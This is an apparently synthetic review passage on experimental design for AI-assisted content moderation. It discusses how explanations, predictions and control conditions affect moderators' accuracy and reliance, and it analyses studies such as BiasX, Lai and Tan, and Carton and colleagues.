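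The Alabama joke also shows that a post can be hard in several senses at once. The classifier and GPT-3.5 both missed it, and unaided participants were almost evenly split. The study's rule against prejudiced posts mentions generalisations about "minority demographic groups", and it is reasonable to doubt that Alabamians are a minority in the intended sense. Some of the 40% who let the joke through after reading the expert explanation may have been applying the rule more literally than the researchers did.

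### Testing whether explanations help more on hard posts

Researchers can test whether explanations help on hard posts by comparing participants with and without explanations on those posts. To test whether explanations help more on hard posts than on easy ones, they also have to measure the gain on easy posts and compare the two gains. This is a test for an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of explanations depends on how hard the post is.

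A gain that is statistically significant on hard posts but not on easy ones doesn't establish that explanations help more on hard posts, though reporting it this way is a common shortcut. Suppose explanations add 7 points on hard posts and 4 on easy posts, each with a margin of error of 5. Only the gain on hard posts is clearly above zero, but the difference between the gains is 3 points with a margin of about 7, so the explanations may well have helped equally on both.

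The usual test is a regression on the log-odds of a correct decision, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log-odds(correct) = b₀ + b₁·E + b₂·H + b₃·E·H

E is 1 if the participant saw an explanation and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 if the post was hard and 0 if it was easy. The effect of an explanation is b₁ on an easy post and b₁ + b₃ on a hard one, so the interaction, b₃, is the difference between the two effects. If b₃ is zero, explanations change the odds by the same factor for easy and hard posts.

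Zhang and colleagues compared the conditions within each group of posts but did not report a test of whether explanations helped more on hard posts than on easy ones. Their averages allow a rough estimate. Expert explanations added about 7.5 points on the 20 hard posts and took away 1.0 on the easy ones, a difference of 8.5 points, with a margin of about 4 points either way if the decisions are treated as independent. The odds show the same pattern, as expert explanations multiplied the odds of choosing the exact label by about 1.3 on hard toxic posts, 1.4 on hard non-toxic posts and 0.9 on easy ones. For these 30 posts, correct explanations probably helped more on the hard ones. Model explanations show no such pattern, since their average effect on the hard posts was close to zero.

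Interactions are harder to detect than simple effects, and a test that finds none may have too small a sample to detect one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a test of whether the effect of explanations depended on the AI's prediction being right. The interaction had an odds ratio of 0.83, where 1 means no interaction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.86. That range allows for a large interaction in either direction. The researchers rightly urged caution in interpreting the result because the sample was small.

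### Ceiling effects on easy posts

If participants already judge 97% of easy posts correctly, an explanation can raise their accuracy on those posts by at most 3 percentage points. If it raised accuracy on hard posts by 7 points, the researcher would find an interaction between difficulty and explanation that partly reflects the limited room for improvement on easy posts.

Whether explanations help more on hard posts depends on how the gain in accuracy is measured. If an explanation raised accuracy from 57% to 64% on hard posts and from 97% to 97.7% on easy ones, the gain in percentage points would be ten times as large on the hard posts, but the odds of a correct decision would rise by a factor of roughly 1.3 in both groups. A platform that wants to know how many mistakes an explanation would prevent needs the change in percentage points, while a psychologist who wants to know whether people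 use explanations differently on hard posts has more reason to look at the odds.

In BiasX, expert explanations may have failed to help on easy posts because they had almost nothing useful to add. Two-way scores for judging these posts toxic or non-toxic were already near the ceiling, at 97% and 98%. Four-way accuracy was only about 85%, but with expert explanations, about four-fifths of the remaining errors were correct about whether the post was toxic and wrong only about severity, such as choosing Moderate for a post that deserved Block. A sentence about who the post insults is little help in deciding between those two.

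A better design would use posts of many levels of difficulty, including some that unaided people get right 75% or 85% of the time, and test whether the benefit of explanations grows steadily as the posts get harder. The researchers would first need to measure difficulty in a pilot with separate participants. They would still need a group without explanations in the main experiment, because pilot participants will have misjudged some of the chosen posts by bad luck, and new participants will do better on those posts with or without help.

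### Noisy labels among the hard posts

When a classifier contradicts a label, the label may be wrong, so picking posts by the classifier's errors concentrates bad labels. If 50 of 1,000 posts are mislabelled, and a classifier finds the true answer 90% of the time whether or not the label is right, it would contradict 95 of the 950 correct labels and 45 of the 50 wrong ones. Mislabelled posts would then make up 5% of the collection but 32% of the classifier's apparent errors.

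If an experiment includes mislabelled posts, a good explanation can lower measured accuracy, because participants who follow it will reach the true answer and be marked wrong. Saha and colleagues dropped puzzles when the people explaining them rejected the label. Zhang and colleagues removed mislabelled posts by hand. Such checks are worthwhile, but they make the result depend on the checkers' judgment and work only if the post has a true answer.

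Many posts near the line between hateful and offensive may have no single correct label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines such posts in HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators marked the words behind their decisions. In 73% of the cases where two annotators chose different labels for a post, they had still marked substantially overlapping words. They saw the same evidence but disagreed about how much it took to call a post hateful. Highlighting those words could not have settled the disagreement, because both annotators had already found them.

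### Posts that are hard only for an old classifier

The classifier behind BiasX's hard posts was a small model the researchers had trained for the purpose, and language models have improved a lot since. A footnote in the paper already reports that GPT-4 correctly classified 80% of the hard toxic posts, compared with 60% for GPT-3.5.

Posts that were hard for the hate speech classifiers of a few years ago are mostly easy for a current model. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on posts that people wrote specifically to fool earlier classifiers. It had a macro-F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 on HateCheck, a set of test cases for known weaknesses such as counter-speech.

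On two collections of ordinary posts with crowdsourced labels, however, GPT-6 Sol scored only 0.68 and 0.78. Everyday comments are unlikely to be harder to understand than posts designed to deceive. On the collection where GPT-6 Sol scored 0.68, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer scored 0.80, which suggests that these scores depend less on ability than on how closely a model's criteria for hate speech happen to match the annotators'. If so, many of the posts counted as GPT-6 Sol's errors are either mislabelled or open to dispute.

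A current model could probably decide many of BiasX's hard posts, so a new experiment should choose its hard posts from those that would still need human review. Newer models should also write correct explanations more often than GPT-3.5 did, which makes the expert condition in BiasX a better guide to what software can offer today. But the experiment tested those explanations on posts that the researchers considered clear. On disputed posts that still need human review, the model and the moderator may both lack a correct answer to explain.

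## Telling the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction

Every full explanation in BiasX also conveyed a verdict. A participant who read "Implies women are physically weak" learned both what might be wrong with the post and that someone or something had already judged it to be prejudiced. BiasX had no condition that showed the verdict alone. Its expert explanations may have raised accuracy on hard posts because participants understood the posts better, or because they copied a verdict that was always right. A platform would want to know which, since a label is easier to produce and quicker to read than a sentence of reasoning.

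### The control conditions

Separating the two effects takes a condition in which participants see the prediction and no explanation. Other conditions deal with other doubts.

| Condition | What the participant sees with the post | What a comparison with it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Nothing | People would have done as well by themselves |
| Prediction only | "Likely violation" | The verdict alone produced the gain |
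| Explanation only | Highlights or a reason, but no label | The explanation works only alongside a label |
| Random explanation | The same amount of highlighting, on random words | Any highlighting would have had the same effect |
| Gold explanation | An explanation that people have checked | The format failed only because the model's explanations were bad |
| Model explanation | The model's own explanation | The format succeeds only with explanations better than software can write |

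Few studies have all six, and some still leave out the second. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) compares several kinds of explanation with a control group that sees neither a prediction nor an explanation. The explanations label a claim as true or false, so any gain over the control group could come from the verdict, the reasons, or both. The study also has a more useful comparison, between participants who read two explanations that agree and participants who read two that contradict each other. Both groups have about the same amount to read, but only the first gets a clear verdict.

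An experiment on fake hotel reviews shows how much the prediction-only condition can matter. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked 80 crowd workers per condition to decide whether each of 20 reviews was genuine or invented. The model was right 87% of the time, and its explanation was a heatmap that shaded the ten words that most influenced its prediction.

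| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Showing the prediction with the heatmap raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, but the prediction alone (second row) accounts for 10.8 of them. The remaining 10.6 may not mean that the shaded words helped anyone spot a fake. Because the model was so much more accurate than the participants, anything that persuaded them to follow it would have raised their accuracy, and one sentence about its track record did this slightly better than the heatmap.

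Lai and Tan tested this suspicion with a heatmap that shaded random words. Participants followed 73.4% of the predictions shown with it, significantly more than when predictions had no shading. They followed 78.7% with the real heatmap. So the shaded words carried some information, but part of their influence came from making the prediction look well supported.

Another way to isolate the effect of the explanation is to show it after the prediction. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing the explanation. After the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 33.67% where the prediction was wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% where it was right. This design is efficient because each person serves as their own prediction-only control. However, people who have already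 answered twice may be reluctant to change their minds again, so it could understate the effect an explanation would have if it arrived together with the prediction.

### Explanations that give the answer away

*Label leakage* occurs when an explanation lets the reader work out the predicted label without thinking about the case. Hiding the prediction does not prevent this. Lai and Tan tried to prevent it by shading words according to how strongly they influenced the model, regardless of which label they supported. This is harder in moderation, where software usually highlights only the words that count against a post.

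Counting how often explanations name the label is one way to measure leakage. *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts* (2023), which tested explanations on models, not people, found words such as "addiction" in 5.6% of the explanations written by experts and 8% of those written by novices. The researchers concluded that most of their explanations do not easily give the label away. But this method misses many explanations that imply the label without naming it. For example, "The post calls people from Northfield lazy, as if this were true of the whole town" contains neither "violation" nor "insult", but readers could easily guess the verdict.

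*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) uses a stricter test, in which a second model predicts the answer from the explanation alone. If the prediction is correct, the explanation counts as leaking. The paper then measures how much explanations help in the leaking and non-leaking groups separately and averages the two results, so that a method cannot score well merely by revealing the answers. An experimenter could do the same with people by asking a separate group to guess the verdict from the explanations without the posts.

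Leakage can also make a prediction look safer than it is. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a method that builds its explanation around the predicted label can leave out evidence for other labels. A moderator reading the recycling post would then see "lazy" in yellow and nothing to suggest that neighbours were teasing each other.

Researchers can separate the two effects by showing the same prediction in both conditions, with and without the explanation. Every participant then knows the verdict, so the explanation cannot reveal it. This is simpler than designing explanations that don't reveal the verdict, and better, because a good reason for removing a post supports removing it. An explanation that gave no hint of the verdict would probably be useless to a moderator.

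### Highlighting that did not help

Carton, Mei and Resnick ran the first test of model explanations on toxic comments, and they designed it to avoid the problem with the hotel reviews. First, 108 crowd workers gave their own opinions on whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic, with 54 opinions per comment. Another 480 workers then read 48 comments each and guessed what share of the first group had found each one toxic: under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75%. A random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Workers earned a five-cent bonus for each correct answer.

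Four groups of participants saw the model's prediction, its highlighting, both, or neither. Two more groups saw the prediction with a different kind of highlighting. For one group, it marked only the most toxic passage, and for the other, it marked words that a much simpler classifier treats as toxic wherever they appear. Each of the six groups had 80 people.

Carton and colleagues chose comments that the model often got wrong. The model was right on half of them according to the old labels, and on 37.5% according to the new opinions. Persuading people to follow such an inaccurate model cannot raise their accuracy, so an explanation can help only if it lets them recognise which predictions to reject. The researchers also told participants that the model was "not entirely reliable".

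| Help | Correct | Rated too low | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Highlighting | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% |
| Prediction and highlighting | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% |
| Prediction and most toxic passage | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% |
| Prediction and keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% |

None of the differences in accuracy that the researchers tested was statistically significant. Accuracy was 52.5% with the prediction alone and 52.4% when highlighting was added, so the highlighting made almost no difference. Comparing the 52.4% with the 54.4% of unaided participants would also include the effect of the prediction. The researchers chose the group size to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 points, which implies a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from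 highlighting, but it could have missed a benefit of two or three points.

Seeing the model's prediction influenced people's answers, which matched the predicted category 53.5% of the time when the prediction was shown and 43.2% when it wasn't. People became more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy changed little.

The last two columns of the table need careful interpretation. The paper calls them the false negative and false positive rates. Calculating sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) from these rates gives almost the same d′ with highlighting alone, 1.49 compared with 1.51, but a higher c, 0.37 compared with 0.16. This would suggest that highlighting made participants less willing to call a comment toxic but no worse at recognising one.

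That calculation is not valid. A false negative rate is normally a share of the toxic comments, and a false positive rate a share of the harmless ones. In this paper the two rates and the accuracy add up to 100% in every condition, so all three must be shares of all the judgments. A "false negative" is apparently any rating in too low a category, such as "under 25%" for a comment that 30% of people found toxic.

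The figures support the conclusion that highlighting alone lowered ratings. The overall error rate rose only from 45.5% to 48.6% of judgments, which could be chance, but the share of errors that were too low rose from 61% to 73%. The changes in both kinds of error, too low and too high, were statistically significant. A higher threshold would produce this pattern. Finding out whether sensitivity also changed would require the individual ratings, sorted by each comment's true category.

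Carton and colleagues suspect that participants concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic ones elsewhere. The highlighting may also have revealed the model's prediction. The model classified about half of the comments as non-toxic and highlighted little or nothing in them, so participants may have taken a lack of highlighting as a sign that a comment was non-toxic. When they could also see the prediction, highlighting made them more likely to agree with non-toxic predictions and less likely to agree with toxic ones. But highlighting alone revealed little about the prediction, since participants who saw only the highlighting matched the model's category 43.6% of the time, practically the same as with no help. Highlighted words may show that the model detected something toxic, but not how many people would find it toxic.

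The highlighting may also have failed because, as the researchers point out, the hard part of the task was probably predicting how other people would react to the offensive words rather than finding them. HateXplain's annotators had the same trouble, marking much the same words but choosing different labels.

### Tags that name the intent

Five years later, *Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) found a large gain from marking words in a post. In the experiment, 100 people recruited through Clickworker, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each judged whether about 63 posts were hate speech. Five senior moderators had selected the posts, keeping only those on which at least four of them agreed, so disputed posts like the recycling one were mostly absent.

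The experiment had seven settings. One showed the post alone. Another added highlights with *intent tags*, which name what a phrase does (derogation, threat, hate crime, comparison or animosity). A third added highlights with *group tags*, which name the people a phrase mentions, and a fourth added the classifier's estimate of the probability that the post was hate speech. Each of these three additions also had a random counterpart, with highlights on random words or a random number as the probability.

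| Help | Accuracy with real help | Accuracy with random help |
|---|---|---|
| Intent tags | 79% | 66% |
| Group tags | 68% | 64% |
| Classifier's probability | 71% | 67% |
| None | 67% | – |

Random tags did no better than a plain post, so coloured words alone did not make participants more careful. If the decisions were spread evenly over the settings, each setting had about 900. The 13-point gap between real and random intent tags is substantial, with a margin of error of about 4 points if the decisions are independent. The other two gaps, of 4 points each, are borderline. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but this comes from a test for any difference in accuracy among the seven settings, not for a difference between a particular pair.

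According to the abstract, intent tags let moderators outperform the classifier "by 12.9%". This is a relative increase, from the classifier's 70% accuracy to the participants' 79%, a difference of 9 percentage points. The classifier's accuracy was 70% in every setting except group tags, where it was 64%. Because the classifier was the same, the posts in that setting must have been different. They may have been harder, in which case group tags were more useful than the participants' 68% accuracy suggests.

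The names of the intent tags may reveal the system's prediction. The paper defines all five as kinds of hate speech intent, so a system that tags a phrase as "threat" or "animosity" has already classified the post as hateful. A participant could do well by ignoring the words and answering "hate speech" whenever an intent tag appeared. Group tags reveal much less about the prediction, since many of them mark neutral mentions of a group, and they also helped participants much less. But knowing a post's intent is also more useful than knowing which group it mentions, so the difference could come from either the explanation or the revealed prediction.

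The random tags cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. They fell on random words whether or not the system had found anything hateful, so this control removed both the correct placement of the tags and the verdict implied by their presence. A better control would have tagged random words only in posts where the real system had found an intent. Participants would then have received the same hint without a sensible reason for it. Lai and Tan's random heatmap did not have this problem, because participants saw the prediction either way.

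Two facts suggest that leakage isn't the whole explanation. First, participants who saw the classifier's probability, which gives its verdict directly, reached only 71%. Second, Carvallo and colleagues had trained that classifier on text containing the intent tags. If the presence of a tag had reliably indicated hate speech in the study's posts, the classifier should have learned to use it and scored above 70%. Participants seem to have gained something from reading the tag together with the words it marked, perhaps by rejecting tags that made no sense. The paper doesn't report how often tagged posts were hateful, so we can't tell how well participants could have done using only the presence of a tag.

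### Signals chosen to add to an existing judgment

Most explanations justify a prediction. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, instead train a language model to point out what an existing judgment has missed. They call these observations complementary signals and define their value by the decisions that they make possible:

value of the signals = best accuracy from the judgment and the signals − best accuracy from the judgment alone

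"Best accuracy" here means the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each answer occurs with each combination of judgment and signals. A signal that only repeats information in the judgment has a value of zero. To train the model, the researchers first had a language model list possible signals in the text and mark where each occurred. They then estimated statistically how the signals and the judgment together predict the right answer, and rewarded the model being trained for finding signals that improve on the judgment.

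They tested the method in a preregistered study with 232 participants, recruited online through Prolific. Each participant read 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot and decided whether the chatbot's last response was toxic. The conversations came in four blocks of seven, one for each condition, and the order of the conditions varied between participants. According to the paper, everyone also saw the judgment of one group of earlier annotators, Asian millennial women with a college degree.

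| Additional help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| Signals chosen without regard to the existing judgment | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| Complementary signals | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |
| Direct prediction, "Toxic" or "Not Toxic" | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |

This appears to be the strongest evidence from the three studies that reasons can help participants when a verdict does not. The complementary signals do hint at a verdict, since "promotes violence" and "offers safe alternative" leave little doubt about which answer to give. But participants who were shown the verdict itself did not benefit from it, so a hint of it should not have helped either, unless people find a verdict more convincing when it looks like a reason.

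Participants without signals scored 49.8%, about what they would get by guessing between the two possible answers. They supposedly had the annotators' judgment in front of them, which matches the reference label 84.7% of the time, so anyone who simply copied it should have scored about 85%. The choice of conversations does not explain the gap, because the software drew them at random from the dataset, separately for each participant, without favouring cases where the judgment was wrong. The paper's sample screen for this condition seems to show only the conversation and the questions, so participants may never have seen the judgment.

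Even without it, they should have done better than chance. The paper doesn't explain why they didn't, but one reason may be that the reference labels covered more than toxicity. The conversations came from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), for which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe response. Annotators answered 16 or 24 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their rating "unsafe". The questions covered hate, violence, misinformation, taking sides on controversial topics and promoting brands. Guo and colleagues used the majority's rating as the reference label but asked their participants only whether the response was toxic. A friendly response that repeats a conspiracy theory is unsafe by the dataset's standard, but a participant could reasonably call it not toxic.

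Ordinary disagreement between people is a less likely cause. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) found that on 350 of these conversations, the typical annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the average of all annotators, which is far from perfect but much better than guessing. However, those annotators had the long list of questions to work from.

Participants may also have set too low a threshold for calling a conversation toxic. Just over 60% of the individual ratings in the smaller part of the dataset were "safe", so answering "Not Toxic" every time would probably have scored above 50%. If 30% of the conversations were toxic, and participants flagged 80% of those but also 63% of the harmless ones, they would score 50% even though they had some ability to tell the two apart. Guo and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so readers cannot check whether this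 happened.

The failure of the direct prediction is just as odd, because Guo's participants seem to have almost completely ignored a model that should have been right in nearly nine out of ten cases. If they had adopted its label on only a quarter of the conversations and scored 50% on the rest, they would have reached almost 60% accuracy. Participants in the hotel-review study adopted the prediction about 30% of the time, judging by their gain in accuracy. Even in the Wikipedia study, where the model was usually wrong, the rise in agreement suggests that participants adopted its answer about 18% of the time.

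There is also reason to doubt that the signals helped because they were complementary. By the paper's estimate, they raise the best possible accuracy by 3.1 points, from 84.7% to 87.8%, but participants gained 11.1 points. Most of that gain must come from information that was already in the annotators' judgment but that participants had not used. The format could explain some of the gain, because each complementary signal came with an excerpt from the conversation and a sentence of explanation, while the paper describes the rival signals only as features of the text, such as explicit insults. A fair test of complementarity would present both kinds of signal in the same way.

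My reading of these signals as a lesson in the dataset's standard would predict that participants keep the benefit.

Someone who learns in one block that misinformation counts as toxic should do better in later blocks, with or without signals. The paper reports that accuracy did not rise from block to block and that the advantage of the complementary signals was stable. But the statistical model has no term that lets the advantage vary between blocks, so it assumes this stability without testing it. The model does allow for differences between people, which were large. It estimates that about one participant in six gained nothing from the complementary signals or did worse with them.

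### What could reconcile the three studies

| | Carton and colleagues | Carvallo and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy of the AI's prediction | 37.5% | 70% | About 88% |
| Participants without AI help | 54.4% | 67% | 49.8% |
| With the prediction or probability | 52.5% | 71% | 48.2% |
| With the explanation | 51.4% (highlighting) | 79% (intent tags) | 60.9% (complementary signals) |

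The quality of the AI is an obvious difference, but it does not fully explain the results. Highlighting from a model that is wrong on most of the comments will often mark the wrong words or none, and BiasX found a gain from correct explanations but not from a weaker model's. However, a better model should also make the prediction more useful, and in the study by Guo and colleagues, where the prediction was most accurate, it had no effect.

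The content of the explanations fits the results better. Highlighting shows where a problem might be, while intent tags and complementary signals also identify it. Two of the experiments contain the same contrast. Group tags did little for Carvallo's participants, and in BiasX naming the targeted group made no difference to overall accuracy, while a correct sentence about what the post implied did. Highlighting words or naming groups does not seem to help much unless the explanation also identifies the offence.

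Naming the offence, however, can help participants in two ways. It can draw their attention to something they missed in the post, such as a coded threat, and it can show them what standard the researchers use to define a violation. Carton's participants had little to learn about this standard, because they knew they had to predict a majority's opinion. Guo's participants had a great deal to learn about it, because they were asked a one-word question and the reference label covered everything from violence to brand promotion.

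An experiment could test whether naming the offence helps by teaching participants the rules. It would show everyone the same prediction, name the offence for half of them, and teach half of each group the full rules before they start. If naming the offence helps only those who haven't learned the rules, it works as a substitute for instructions. Such an explanation would then help professional moderators, who already know their platform's policy, much less than crowd workers who are new to the task.

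## Reliance: when people follow the AI and when they should

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the AI's advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines it as behaviour, so a moderator can rely on a classifier she distrusts or overrule one she trusts. *Overreliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right.

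People and classifiers often reach the same answer independently, so comparing people's decisions with the AI's predictions is not enough to measure when people follow the AI and when they should.

### Agreement without influence

Suppose a moderator judges 100 posts before she sees the AI's predictions. She is right about 70 of them and the AI is right about 80.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
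| Moderator right | 56 | 14 |
| Moderator wrong | 24 | 6 |

In a yes-or-no task, she and the AI give the same answer when both are wrong, as well as when both are right. They therefore agree on 62 posts, although the AI has had no chance to influence her. Similarly, participants in the Wikipedia study by Carton and colleagues matched the model's category 43% of the time without seeing it.

Measures of overreliance can go wrong in the same way. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a common definition on which people rely appropriately if they agree with correct recommendations and disagree with wrong ones. By that definition, the moderator over-relies on 6 of the AI's 20 wrong predictions, or 30%, before she has seen any of them. Schemmer and colleagues consider this an ethical problem as well as a statistical one, because it matters whether the AI led someone to make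 a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. A platform can prevent the first kind of mistake by changing what the screen shows, but the second calls for better training or a clearer policy.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports two measures of reliance. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all decisions that match the AI's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person changed their answer to match. The switch fraction excludes coincidental agreement, but it doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones, and it requires researchers to record a first answer.

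### Recording a first answer

In a *sequential* design, participants decide, see the AI's advice and then decide again. In a *concurrent* design, they see the advice with the post and decide once. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Of these, 20 used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, so at least two used both.

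The sequential design is popular because it shows which individual decisions changed. But it doubles the number of decisions and departs from a moderator's usual routine, in which the flag comes first. More seriously, it changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, in order to counter overreliance. This technique, called *cognitive forcing*, can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, according to Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) in *Does More Advice Help?*. A sequential study also makes participants answer first, so it probably understates how often moderators would defer to a flag they see first.

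A bias in the other direction is also possible. Participants who know they will get a second try may not think hard about the first, and if they then correct a careless answer, the AI appears more influential than it was. Paying participants for the accuracy of both answers should reduce this problem.

A concurrent design avoids these difficulties, and with random assignment it can show the average effect, but it can't show who was influenced. In BiasX, for example, fewer participants flagged the joke about Alabama when they saw the model's mistaken explanation, so the explanation must have influenced some of them. But a group average shows only the net effect. If an explanation misleads ten people who would have answered correctly and corrects ten others who would have been wrong, the average stays the same.

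Researchers who can run a larger study could ask a random half of the participants for a first answer. Comparing the final answers of the two halves would show how much asking for a first answer changes people's behaviour.

### The share corrected and the share kept

Schemmer and colleagues use the first answer to calculate two rates. They leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell reliance from coincidence there. From the remaining cases they calculate:

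share corrected = wrong first answers that the person changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

share kept = right first answers that the person kept against the AI's wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

They call the share corrected *relative AI reliance*, and a low value indicates underreliance. They call the share kept *relative self-reliance*, and a low value indicates overreliance.

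In the example, the AI can correct the moderator on 24 posts and mislead her on 14. We assume she never changes an answer when the AI already agrees with her. The table compares two explanations, the second more persuasive than the first.

| | First explanation | More persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 15 of 24 (63%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Right answers kept | 7 of 14 (50%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
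| Final agreement with the AI | 84% | 93% |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 79% |

A study that reported only accuracy would slightly favour the persuasive explanation. The two rates show that this explanation corrects five more of the moderator's mistakes but causes four new ones, and that she seldom keeps a correct answer when the AI disagrees. That becomes harmful if the AI gets worse, for instance because users invent new slang. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls to 70%, its errors remain unrelated to hers, and she corrects her wrong answers and keeps her right ones at the same rates as before. Her accuracy would then be about 73% with the first explanation and 71% with the persuasive one.

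Some real explanations seem to work mainly by persuading people to accept the AI's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares people who received AI advice with and without written explanations. It measures "appropriate reliance", the share of all cases in which people accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

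Results in the wider literature are mixed. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies, in which explanations variously improved appropriate reliance, harmed it or had no effect. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it did harm and six with no clear effect. Their count covers other interventions as well as explanations.

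In practice, the two rates require many judgments because they use only some of the posts, 38 of 100 in the example. A participant who judged 20 posts would see about three on which she was right and the AI was wrong. That is too few to estimate her overreliance, so researchers have to combine data from many participants.

Researchers also haven't settled on shared terms. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists three names for switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one: "appropriate reliance" in the traditional scheme, "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer's, and "beneficial over-reliance" in a third scheme called technology dominance. Readers need to know which scheme a study used to interpret a finding that an explanation "increased over-reliance."

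### Whether the participant could have known better

Another objection comes from decision theory, the study of which choice is best given what a person knows at the time. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Hullman and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses how often people follow the AI with how well they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice.

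In the example of 100 posts, the moderator and the AI disagree on 38, and the AI is right on 24 of those (63%). If nothing on the screen helps her tell which 24, she does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever they disagree. She would then judge 80 posts correctly, more than with either explanation in the table. But her share kept would be zero, and a researcher would record 14 cases of overreliance, even though she had made the best use of what she knew.

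Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this argument. They agree that if the AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should follow whichever is more accurate on average, themselves or the AI. They intend their rates for tasks in which some errors follow a pattern that a person could notice. Whether the rates suit a particular experiment therefore depends on whether its participants had the means to notice such a pattern, which few experimenters check. One way to check is to use the calculation behind the complementary signals in COMPLLLM, which Guo and colleagues developed later. It estimates the best accuracy that anyone could reach with the information on the screen.

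The framework compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It divides their shortfall into two parts, one due to following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and one due to following it on the wrong posts. The distinction is easier to see by comparing the moderator with someone who follows the AI equally often but on randomly chosen posts. With the first explanation, the moderator sides with the AI in 22 of the 38 disagreements. Random choices at that rate would give about 76% accuracy, so her judgment adds roughly two points. With the persuasive explanation, she sides with the AI 31 times, and her judgment adds less than one point. Her accuracy rose because she deferred more often to an AI that was usually right, even though she got slightly worse at spotting its mistakes.

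In decision theory, whether to follow a prediction also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a platform considers a missed threat much worse than a wrongful removal, its moderators should accept a prediction of "violation" on weaker evidence than a prediction of "no violation". A single figure for overreliance combines wrongly accepted predictions of both kinds.

The share kept is still useful. A platform would have no reason to employ moderators if it wanted them to accept every prediction, and many platforms say they keep people in the process to catch the AI's errors. Fok and Weld call it naive to believe that people provide meaningful oversight if explanations only make them trust the AI blindly. The share kept measures that oversight more directly, even where a low figure is not the moderator's fault.

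### Planting errors on purpose

Measuring overreliance requires wrong advice, which an accurate model rarely gives. If the AI is right 95% of the time, someone who judges 40 posts will see about two wrong predictions. Many researchers therefore select posts that the model gets wrong, as Carton and colleagues did, or write the wrong advice themselves. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 15 studies used a real AI system and seven used a simulated one.

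Researchers can plant errors in the AI's output to control what kinds of mistakes participants see and how often, but the frequency is usually unrealistic. Participants who notice several mistakes may become wary of all the AI's output, whereas a moderator whose tool has been right all week may stop checking it. These experiments are therefore better for comparing how people respond to different errors than for predicting how often moderators will accept one.

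*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment on hate speech, used 100 tweets from HateXplain, including 50 on which the original annotators had disagreed. GPT-3 explained both why each tweet was hateful and why it was not, whatever its label. Participants rated how hateful the tweet was after seeing no explanation, one explanation, or both side by side.

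The paper reports that the explanations could lead people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. Wrong explanations seem to have been more convincing when they called a harmless tweet hateful than when they called a hateful tweet harmless. When GPT-3 was simply asked why a harmless tweet was hateful, people rated its explanations 3.37 out of 5 for persuasiveness on average, higher than the 3.03 they gave its correct explanations of why such tweets were harmless. Its explanations of why hateful tweets were harmless scored only 2.33. For example, one harmless tweet told someone to "ban the nazis" before worrying about the author's own tweets, and GPT-3's explanation said that this downplayed the severity of Nazi ideology.

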